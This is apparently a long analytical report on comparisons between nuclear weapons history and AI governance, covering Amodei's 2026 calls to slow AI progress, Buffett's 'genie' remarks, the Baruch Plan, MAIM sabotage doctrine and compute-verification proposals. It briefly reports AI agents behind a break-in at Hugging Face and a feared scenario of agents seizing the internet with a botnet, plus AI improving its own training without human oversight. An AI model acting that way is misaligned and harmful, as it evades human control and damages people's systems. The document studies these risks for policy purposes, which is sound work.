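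Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned over what he saw as the industry's disregard for the risk that AI could annihilate humanity, according to The Korea Times. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that his posts spread widely online four days before Amodei's next essay, so on 8 September. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* attributes the warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" to more than one Anthropic researcher. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction and that members of Congress responded by urging new rules.

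Their warning included a date, unlike the 2023 statement, and that date was much closer than Hinton's. He had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI would end humanity within thirty years. Their warning also concerned the responsibility of AI's makers. In 2000, Joy had asked scientists to speak out against dangerous work even if it ended their careers, and Coxon came close to doing that. The newsletter writer Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

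On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", borrowing the title of the July letter. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, as Good had predicted in 1965, and if left unchecked this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

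He was unusually specific about how and when the harm could happen. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. This could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm could grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. Readers can picture this far more easily than "extinction". But the damage would be much smaller than that of a nuclear war, and the essay's case for comparable harm depends on what later systems might do.

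Amodei asked for three things:

- Independent evaluators should work inside every leading AI company with the access of an employee, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- AI companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult.
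- The United States and its allies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Nuclear history served mainly as a model for the last of these. Amodei imagined four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. For one of them, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, he cited the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American-Soviet negotiations that began in 1969, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The newspaper objected that satellites can count missiles, while nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. It also noted that Amodei wanted the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China.

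The appeals called for research in 2015, for treating AI risk as a global priority in 2023, for specific prohibitions in 2025 and for a slower pace in 2026. They did not become steadily stricter, since the pause letter of March 2023 asked for more than Amodei did, and OpenAI had already suggested a yearly limit that May. The larger change was in who made the appeals. Altman had complained about the pause letter in 2023. Three years later, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI, too, would take in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably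 concludes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

Governments were less receptive. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to NDTV. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser who wrote to The Straits Times in Singapore, thought Amodei had learned the wrong lesson from SALT. He argued in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that labels such as "authoritarian" and "grave danger" made talks less likely, and that the two sides could more easily agree on what they both stood to lose. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI a year before.

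In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi replied in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei merely asserts that careful work can make the risks small, and that if he is wrong, a somewhat slower race still ends badly.

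### The Oppenheimer comparison

Journalists often call this AI's "Oppenheimer moment", the point when the makers of a powerful technology understand what they have made and feel obliged to warn people about it. The phrase caught on in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* was released and Nolan said that leading AI researchers were applying the phrase to themselves. Hendrycks had already compared the signatories of the May statement to the atomic scientists who warned about what they had created.

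Oppenheimer is a complicated model for the claim about responsibility, because he turned to warning and international control only once the weapon existed. The heads of AI companies are giving their warnings before the catastrophe they fear, while continuing to build. They also have a power that Oppenheimer lacked, since he worked for a government and President Harry Truman decided whether to use the bomb. War on the Rocks compares Altman and Amodei with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each of them could also make a decision that harms millions of people. The harm from their decisions would come later, when someone misused a model they had released.

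In September 2026, Alberto described a fearful industry facing fearless governments as a replay of "Oppenheimer vs Truman". Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman was annoyed and did not want to see him again. Trump's reply to Amodei recalls that meeting. But Oppenheimer could not have slowed the American bomb programme by himself, whereas an AI company can delay its own models without the president's permission, even if a competitor then overtakes it.

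Amodei has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard and recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to Anthropic's staff, according to Minval Politika. The comparison fits rather well. Fearing a German bomb, Szilard helped persuade the American government in 1939 to take up nuclear research. In July 1945 he circulated a petition urging Truman to hold back from using the bomb on Japan, but it failed. Amodei likewise argues that democracies must build advanced AI before their enemies do, and restrain themselves while doing it.

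### From the bomb to Chernobyl

Later in the autumn the comparisons became more varied. In late September a former planner of American nuclear operations urged policymakers to borrow from every part of nuclear policy. His Townhall opinion column, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), begins with command, arguing that a named person should answer for what the most dangerous AI systems do, that two people should have to approve any irreversible action, and that the authorities should have the legal power to shut a system down. He also wanted chip controls, licences for the most capable models, and a credible threat to sabotage another country's reckless bid for superintelligence. He opposed any freeze that China might ignore. He took the failure of the Baruch Plan to show that a country in the lead will not give up its advantage in return for a promise.

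Orlando Sentinel's October column *Out Of Control* (2026) uses the comparison to draw attention back to nuclear weapons. It agrees that governments are doing less about AI than they once did about nuclear weapons. But the columnist complains that a single post by an AI executive can cause front-page alarm, while the modernisation of nuclear forces in Washington, Moscow and Beijing hardly troubles anyone. He wants independent evaluators to be present when governments revise their nuclear doctrines as well.

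Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI carried out a US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk in 2024, expected an accident to make leaders act where warnings had failed. They called it an "AI Chernobyl", after the reactor that exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. In Shapira's interview with them, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris described an AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. He thought a treaty had no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expected Trump to negotiate a pause directly with Xi after such a disaster, but said nobody yet had the technology to confirm that China had stopped.

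## What did Warren Buffett say about AI and the nuclear genie?

Warren Buffett spoke about AI as an outsider. He ran Berkshire Hathaway, an American company that owns close to 200 businesses, for six decades and was known for explaining money in language ordinary people could follow, as CNA's *Warren Buffett, investing titan who appealed to the masses, dies at 96* recounts. About 40,000 people a year travelled to Omaha to hear him answer questions at the annual meeting. He made the nuclear comparison there in 2023 and 2024, and CNBC broadcast another version in January 2026. His main point was that nobody can undo the invention. He didn't estimate the danger or propose a way to deal with it.

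### The answer of May 2024

On 4 May 2024, a shareholder from San Francisco asked Buffett how he thought new technology, "especially generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or video), would affect more traditional industries. Buffett Knowledge Map's *2024 Annual Meeting* transcribes his full reply. Buffett, then 93, said he didn't know anything about AI, but he did not deny that it mattered. He reminded the audience that he had said the year before that developing nuclear weapons let the genie out of the bottle. He said the power of that genie "scares the hell out of me" and that he knew no way to get it back in.

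Buffett said AI was "somewhat similar" to the nuclear genie. He began to say the AI genie was out of the bottle, then corrected himself to "part-way out". He said AI was enormously important and "it's going to be done by somebody", so people might wish they had never seen this genie, or it might do wonderful things. He added that he was certainly not the person to judge.

He added that he could not have judged whether to test the atomic bomb either. He recalled that the United States had thought the weapon absolutely necessary, and that a physicist, whom he remembered as Edward Teller, had warned that the test might ignite the atmosphere and end civilisation. Buffett used the story to explain why his own opinion was worth so little, whereas Bill Joy had told much the same story in 2000 to warn about what scientists will risk under pressure.

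Buffett's one example of harm from AI came from his own experience. He had recently seen a fake video of himself, with his voice and his kind of clothes, delivering a message he had never given. He said his wife and daughter could not have told the difference, and joked that he would practically have sent money to himself. He imagined a parent receiving a fake plea from a daughter who had supposedly just crashed her car and needed $50,000. Scamming had always been part of American life, he said, but with this technology it would be "the growth industry of all time".

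Buffett finished by saying he had no advice on how the world should handle AI, because he didn't think people knew how to handle the nuclear genie either. He said AI had "enormous potential for good and enormous potential for harm", and he did not know how it would turn out. He had talked about fraud, but he did not answer the shareholder's question about what would happen to traditional industries.

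### The atom bomb and Einstein's line in 2023

Buffett made his earlier comparison on 6 May 2023, a little over three weeks before the Statement on AI Risk, so he was not repeating the statement. According to *Warren Buffett likens unleashing of A.I. to that of atomic bomb* (Mollman, 2023), Bill Gates had shown him ChatGPT three months before. Buffett found its abilities amazing, but something that could do all kinds of things worried him a little, "because I know we won't be able to un-invent it". He said the United States had invented the atom bomb for a very good reason, but asked whether unleashing that ability was good for the next 200 years of the world.

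Mollman quotes Buffett comparing AI to the atomic bomb, but does not quote him mentioning a genie. Buffett may have used the genie image elsewhere in the meeting, or added it a year later when recalling his remarks.

Buffett also borrowed from Albert Einstein, who wrote that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking" and that people were therefore drifting towards "unparalleled catastrophe". Buffett said AI "can change everything in the world except how men think and behave". By leaving out the catastrophe, he turned Einstein's forecast into a remark about human nature. The remark places the danger in the people who use AI, so it fits a fear of misuse but has little to do with losing control of AI.

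That same week, Buffett joked about extinction to WOWT, a television station in Omaha. He said Gates should bring the computer back when Buffett could ask it, "How are you going to get rid of the human race?" He wanted to see the answer and "pull the plug out before it does it". The joke works only if somebody can still pull the plug, and people who warn about loss of control doubt that.

Buffett was not in awe of AI's intelligence, either. In 2023 his business partner, Charlie Munger, drew applause by saying that "old-fashioned intelligence works pretty well". Buffett added that nothing in AI would replace Ajit Jain, who ran Berkshire's insurance business. Mollman misheard "Ajit" as "the G" and explained artificial general intelligence to readers, but the notes in University of Maryland's *2023 Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting* have the right name. *Warren Buffett's AI caution foresaw growing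 dichotomy in its development* (2026) reports that in 2025 Buffett said he would rather have Jain than everything developed in AI over the next ten years, so he probably did not expect superintelligence within the decade.

### Columbus could turn back

In a CNBC programme about his life, broadcast on 13 January 2026, Warren Buffett said that even the people who were smartest about AI admitted they did not know where it was going. Columbus did not know where he was going either, Buffett said, but he could "always turn around and go back", whereas now "the genie is out of the bottle". IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Compares the Risks of the Rapid Rise of AI* quotes the passage.

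This is a better argument than the genie comparison alone. Many explorers and inventors have not known where they were going, and that did little harm as long as they could stop. Ignorance becomes dangerous when a step can't be reversed. But Buffett no longer said the genie was "part-way" out, as he had in 2024. The earlier wording was more accurate, because a company can still hold back a model it has not released.

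CNBC's *Warren Buffett* (2026) advertised "never-before-seen interviews" without saying when the channel recorded them. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported the day after the broadcast that the Buffett interview had taken place about half a year earlier. That would put it in mid-2025, while Buffett was still chief executive, though Globes gives no exact date and no other report confirms it. In any case, he spoke before the break-in at Hugging Face and before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace.

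### His older fear

Buffett had worried about nuclear weapons for much longer. In Berkshire's 2015 annual report, he wrote that he and Munger were "powerless" against one danger, a successful "cyber, biological, nuclear, or chemical attack" on the United States. In 2017, during a period of tension with North Korea, he called nuclear weapons "the only real cloud on the horizon" for the American economy (Shen, 2017). He said that the country's other problems got solved but this was "the ultimate problem", and that millions of Americans would have died if Kennedy and Khrushchev had not behaved in the 1960s.

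According to Globes, Buffett was one of the largest funders of organisations working against the spread of nuclear weapons, paid for projects to secure nuclear material around the world, and worked closely with Sam Nunn, a former US senator. In the CNBC programme he complained that the only progress since the war had been to go from one nuclear country to "eight, going on nine", although there were already nine. He said some of the people in charge would frighten you with a pop gun. He also said he would spend his fortune in five seconds if it could persuade three countries to leave "the nuclear game" permanently.

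Buffett compared AI to nuclear weapons, the thing he feared most, but he could be far more specific about the nuclear danger. He could name the countries and leaders involved and say what he would pay for. His reported remarks include no similar offer for AI, although Infobae's *Warren Buffett cuestionó el éxito de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he said wealth could not solve AI's harms either.

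### From the genie to a fake phone call

Buffett clearly made only one of the claims that people make with the nuclear comparison, which is that the technology can't be undone. His phrase "enormous potential for harm" is a vague statement about scale. His remark that "it's going to be done by somebody" suggests a race, but he did not mention rival states. He did not call for inspectors or a treaty, or say that AI's makers had any special duty.

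He was in no position to lecture them, since he had started Berkshire's investment in Alphabet, Google's parent company. In June 2026, while he was still chairman, Berkshire invested another $10 billion to help pay for Alphabet's AI infrastructure. This is consistent with what he said in Omaha, because an investor who believes that somebody will build the technology anyway can tell himself that his money makes little difference. Every company in a race can reason the same way, which is partly why races are hard to stop.

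The fake video shows how a non-specialist can make the danger concrete. Buffett did not need to understand how the software worked, because he had seen his own face in the video and knew who might be fooled. People usually respond more strongly to an example like this than to a word like "extinction". His fear was also well founded, since in November 2025 Berkshire warned the public about AI-generated YouTube videos showing Buffett making comments he never made.

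Buffett's example does not support his comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, because he did not connect this kind of fraud to a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. A family that loses $50,000 is harmed, but a bank can sometimes recover the money, and relatives can agree on a password before the next call. Shareholders who went home worried about AI were probably worried about scam calls.

### How reporters and obituary writers used the remark

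Accounts from 2024 emphasized different parts of Buffett's remarks. Fortune (2024) mentioned the scams before the nuclear weapons, as did an NBC Connecticut headline. *2024 Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting* (Kass, 2024), a finance professor's notes, included the genie and the scams but left out the wonderful things AI might do.

Other reports made Buffett's warning stronger than it was. The headline of Axios' *Warren Buffett* called AI a genie that "scares the hell out of me", but Buffett had said this about nuclear weapons. The article quoted him correctly further down, then ended by counting him among those who see AI as an existential risk or expect it to surpass human intelligence, though he had said neither. Hopkins (2024), in *Warren Buffett*, wrote that Buffett was urging caution in developing AI, above a transcript in which he says he has no advice. Quartz correctly reported that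 nuclear weapons were what scared him.

Buffett died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. Berkshire announced his death that day (Hanson, 2026, *Warren Buffett, billionaire Berkshire Hathaway icon, dead at 96*, Newsweek). TIME published an obituary (Semuels, 2026, *Warren Buffett, ‘The Rock Star of Capitalism,’ Dies*).

Several later articles credited Buffett with foreseeing the AI debate. *Warren Buffett's AI caution foresaw growing dichotomy in its development* linked his words to the company heads who were now calling for a slowdown. They share his view that even experts cannot say where AI is going, but Buffett had not asked anyone to slow down. Infobae wrote that he and Gates both thought AI needed rules before its damage became hard to repair. Gates had asked for planning and policies, but Buffett's reported remarks contain no such request.

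Mint also got a date wrong. Its obituary says that Buffett spoke of AI's "enormous potential for good and enormous potential for harm" at the annual meeting in May 2026, but the words are in the transcript of the May 2024 meeting. Fox Business' *Warren Buffett compares AI to nuclear weapons, warns of scamming potential* quoted them at the time, and Globes had already quoted them, with the correct date, in January 2026. Mint also notes that Buffett had announced in November 2025 that he would stop addressing the meetings. He did give an interview to CNBC (2026) during the meeting on 2 May 2026, so he could have talked about AI that day. A deepfake of Buffett opened the question session at that meeting, as Berkshire's light-hearted demonstration of how convincing such impersonations had become.

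## How far does the comparison hold?

The nuclear comparison fits the politics of AI better than the technology. Governments compete over AI, distrust each other's proposals and guard their secrets, much as they did with nuclear technology in 1946. But AI is software, private companies build most of it, and inspectors have no instrument that can detect an AI model the way a radiation detector detects plutonium. How much these differences matter depends on which of the five claims someone is making.

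### What researchers get from the comparison

In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, nuclear history is more encouraging about some problems than others. Researchers who study the first atomic years mostly find failures, such as leaked secrets and collapsed plans for international control. Those interested in security borrow ideas about deterrence. People who want an international body for AI disagree about whether anyone could check that countries were complying. Those who study domestic safety rules are the most hopeful, because regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines already have methods worth adapting.

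The reviewed authors largely agree that AI is intangible and hard to monitor, that it improves much faster than nuclear technology did, and that companies rather than governments lead its development. Critics have used such differences to reject the comparison. Hatz cites a 2023 critique by Divyansh Kaushik, who objected that nuclear weapons are one narrow type of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy. She also cites Ian Stewart's argument, published that year in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI is hard to detect because it is digital.

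Hatz thinks the critics overlook what researchers use the comparison for. Researchers use it in three ways that don't require the two technologies to be much alike. Deterrence theory gives them a precise vocabulary for describing rivalry over AI, including how it differs from the Cold War. They also learn from nuclear failures what to avoid. And they can discuss radical proposals for AI more easily because the physicist Niels Bohr seriously proposed something equally radical to Churchill and Roosevelt, the international control of atomic energy.

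This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defence of the comparison as people make it in public. A public figure who says AI is like the bomb is usually claiming a resemblance, and has to show that it exists. If every difference between AI and nuclear technology also counts as a useful lesson, no difference could count against the comparison. Hatz's selection of works also favours her conclusion. She included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and someone who thought the history irrelevant would be unlikely to write one.

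### The scale of the harm

A physicist can calculate roughly what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but nobody can do the same for a superintelligence. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy, lists this among the differences between the two technologies. It suggests that it may be easier to understand how a nuclear weapon is dangerous, whereas the accident risks of AI are "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the comparison more broadly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt.

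The bomb looked speculative until shortly before governments committed to it, and disagreement among experts was a poor guide to whether anyone could build it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how far apart the early estimates were. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of 44 tons for the critical mass, the amount of uranium needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction. No aircraft could have carried such a bomb. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated "something like a pound or two" for nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. The true figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms. Both estimates were badly wrong, but the second persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously.

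This history is a reason not to dismiss the claim about scale, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Frisch and Peierls could use a theory of fission to work out which quantities to estimate, and later experiments could correct their estimates. Researchers have no equivalent theory that connects the size or skill of an AI system to the number of people it might kill.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects most uses of AI to remain governable by ordinary means and thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its rare, extreme outcomes. Makrehchi suggests watching for signs such as AI systems starting to improve their own training substantially without human oversight, or harm growing faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. The evidence on the first sign became more worrying in 2026, when Amodei wrote that AI systems were increasingly helping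 to build their successors. They were still some way from doing so without human oversight.

The comparison may understate the problem of accidents. Zaidi and Dafoe think the accident risks of nuclear weapons are probably easier to manage than those of advanced AI, because bombs and power plants are not intelligent systems that adapt to their surroundings.

### How long a lead lasts

People cannot undo an invention, but they can sometimes delay its spread, and nuclear history gives some idea of how long. The United States tested a fission bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Spying helped the Soviet programme catch up quickly. Soviet agents supplied perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages, and historians often estimate that this saved the programme one to two years.

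Attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed the information they were meant to hide. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two editions line by line and learned from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

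Ord concludes from this that safety research has to happen while companies are building more powerful AI, and can't wait until just before AI reaches human-level general intelligence, as some people have suggested. He estimates that even a company as secure as wartime Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. Those rivals would then be so close behind that the company would have almost no time to work on safety.

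Ord acknowledges that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and that they had advantages that may not recur. Communism attracted many students and scientists, and the Soviet Union was a wartime ally, so a spy could believe he was helping a friendly country. Ord still guesses that spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in openness could motivate leakers today. That seems plausible, but the range of two months to two years comes from a few wartime programmes, so it is better treated as a warning than as a forecast.

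In one important way, AI is harder to contain than the bomb was. After Hiroshima, many Americans believed there was a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviets build a bomb. Scientists worked hard to explain that no such secret existed, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The basic science was already public, and a country also needed expertise, factories and money. Isotope separation, the slow work of extracting uranium-235, took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The weights of an AI model are much closer to the secret that people imagined in 1945. Someone who steals them gets the finished model, and needs far less computing power to run it than its developer needed to train it.

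Controlling materials also works only for a time. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore was too common for their advantage to last. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests a similar limit for AI chips: controls on compute may affect when dangerous capabilities become available and to whom, but not whether they do. American restrictions on chip exports also give other countries a reason to build supply chains without American parts. On this view, the controls mainly give governments time to prepare, which they waste if they do nothing else.

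### Is it a race?

Most scholars in Hatz's review reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and much of the rivalry is commercial. They accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. Some prefer "technology race", which leaves room for motives such as profit and prestige.

Renaming the competition does not make it safe. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fear of falling behind in an arms race with the uncertainty of a race for a patent. In the model, competitors are especially dangerous when they are closely matched. Spending on safety can also backfire, because a developer who feels safer may release an immature system sooner. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to assume that better safety research makes a slower pace unnecessary.

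The strategic value of nuclear weapons also levels off, which may not be true of AI. Once a country has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker, additional weapons are worth much less. The superpowers built far more than they needed anyway, but each could eventually agree to limits without becoming defenceless. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. If they are right, a country that accepts a limit on AI may be giving up more than a country that accepts a limit on warheads.

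Governments can also badly misjudge their rivals. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, but the German programme did not get far, and Ord finds that the Americans and British did surprisingly little spying on it until late in the war. After 1945 the Americans underestimated the Soviets. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, dismissed Soviet industry in 1948 as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation", and the Soviets tested their first bomb the following year. Claims in 2026 that China is several years behind in AI, or about to overtake, deserve caution too.

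### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most direct attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI was *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if a country tried to build an AI that could dominate rival great powers, those powers would spy on the project and sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, each side would hold back from a reckless bid for superintelligence. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hatz notes that it was one of three parts of their strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and similar groups and strengthening American competitiveness.

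Part of the idea is well founded. Countries have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes. The Allies sabotaged German supplies of heavy water, which physicists wanted for reactors, and Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. A large data centre is an easier target than a submarine, because it cannot move and needs a lot of electricity and cooling.

But MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction on the point that matters most for deterrence, which is what triggers an attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, it would strike before any attack, because it judged that a rival's project had become too dangerous. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or serving a popular chatbot. A government that relied on MAIM could therefore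 attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The threat of sabotage would also give a country reason to hide, disperse or bury its data centres, and its rival would then have reason to attack early. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of this and recommended clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more transparency. These measures would help, but they require rivals to agree on what counts as a reckless bid, and a government that could get such an agreement would have less need for sabotage. Hatz values MAIM as an example of nuclear concepts adapted to new conditions, but it is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

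### What the Baruch Plan teaches

Bernard Baruch opened his speech to the United Nations in June 1946 by calling the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan revised the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which consultants led by Oppenheimer had drafted that spring. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history, the original report relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch changed it partly out of vanity, because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work.

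He concentrated on abolishing the veto over punishments, but critics at the time saw that this hardly mattered. If a great power had broken the treaty, the United Nations could have done little about it with or without a veto, and the other countries could have gone to war without its approval.

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their ore supplies, and that both were secret. He said the United States was asking to see them first, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

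Even a fairer sequence might not have solved the underlying problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, which Stalin considered a threat to the country's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have produced an agreement in 1946, because both governments also had strong reasons to want the bomb.

AI negotiators face the same two difficulties. If a proposal asked China to reveal its data centres while the United States kept its lead in chips, Beijing would see it much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups in Hatz's review, conclude that a country cannot expect its rivals to see a plan to lock in its advantage as fair. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. Washington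 and Beijing have no comparable shared understanding of a stable balance in AI.

But the plan's failure is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against judging by the outcome alone. The years after 1944 also show that officials will consider radical ideas in a crisis. For a while, influential Americans seriously discussed giving up their country's monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, so international control of AI may not be as politically unthinkable as some people say.

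### The argument over an IAEA for AI

Critics of an IAEA for AI usually begin with verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. No comparable method can detect in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet give answers that the whole field would accept.

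Other objections concern the IAEA itself. Writers cited by Hatz mention its trouble with enforcement, the slowness of international institutions, and the leading role of private companies in AI. Many of them would rather combine functions from several bodies, including those that set aviation standards and those that assess climate science, than copy any one body.

Baker (2023) gives the most detailed reply in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker focuses on whether inspectors could check how a developer trains an AI system, rather than on what the system might do. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips. A treaty could require those chips to keep a record of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Inspectors could then visit data centres to confirm that the chips and their records were genuine, without needing to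 understand the model.

Baker then looks for nuclear precedents that answer likely objections. Governments might refuse to disclose where their data centres are, but the Americans and Soviets told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Companies might worry about spies among the inspectors, but under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover concealed their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips would cost no more than existing nuclear inspections if the rules applied only to very large training projects in data centres.

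The nuclear record also shows that inspections can start weak and improve. Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they visited. The IAEA learned how far Iraq had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. It then developed a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places, often at a day's notice. Baker finds no known major failure under the strongest version of each type of nuclear inspection.

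That record is less impressive than it sounds, because few countries have tried to cheat under the stronger rules. Iran is the only known case of a country pursuing a weapons programme while the Additional Protocol applied to it, and that case is disputed because Iran denies wanting a bomb. Baker's conclusion also depends on engineers developing chip records that are secure, private and cheap, and on governments creating a modest inspection system before they need a strong one. Sastry and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024. They judged that, with the techniques then available, monitoring what computers are doing was probably too intrusive for an international agreement. They recommended pilot projects modelled on a joint American-Soviet experiment in 1988, which tested whether seismic instruments could measure underground nuclear explosions.

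Baker and the sceptics are partly discussing different things. Checking how much computing power a developer used may become feasible, but checking whether the resulting model is safe remains an unsolved scientific problem. An agency that could check only computing power would still help to enforce a limit on large training runs, though it could not certify that a model below the limit was harmless.

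Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole approach. They think restricting AI to a few trusted owners would be hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power, and they would rather build resilience, such as better cyber defences and protection against engineered diseases. But Sastry and colleagues also want societies to use whatever time the controls provide to prepare for the spread of capable AI. A government could pursue both controls and resilience, although money and attention for one would leave less for the other.

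### What would an inspector count?

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, so obtaining 25 kilograms requires at least 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium and a large plant to separate the uranium-235, and inspectors can look for such an operation.

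Suppose a plutonium plant starts the year with 800 kilograms, receives 200 and ships out 150. Its accounts should show 850 kilograms remaining. If inspectors measure only 842, 8 kilograms appear to be missing, which is one significant quantity. But a 1 percent error in measuring 850 kilograms would be 8.5 kilograms, so the plutonium might not be missing. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and checks of the building's layout.

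Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in training to identify the models that need the closest attention. A reasonable estimate for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 290,000 days to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips could do it in about 29 days, and about 800 in a year.

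An inspector could therefore treat 800 of these chips as a significant quantity. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the inspector would have to notice if 0.8 percent of them disappeared, which is about as demanding as the plutonium example. Counting would be easier in some ways, because chips can carry serial numbers and, unlike plutonium, do not get stuck in pipes. But chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store of them would be harder to detect than one of plutonium.

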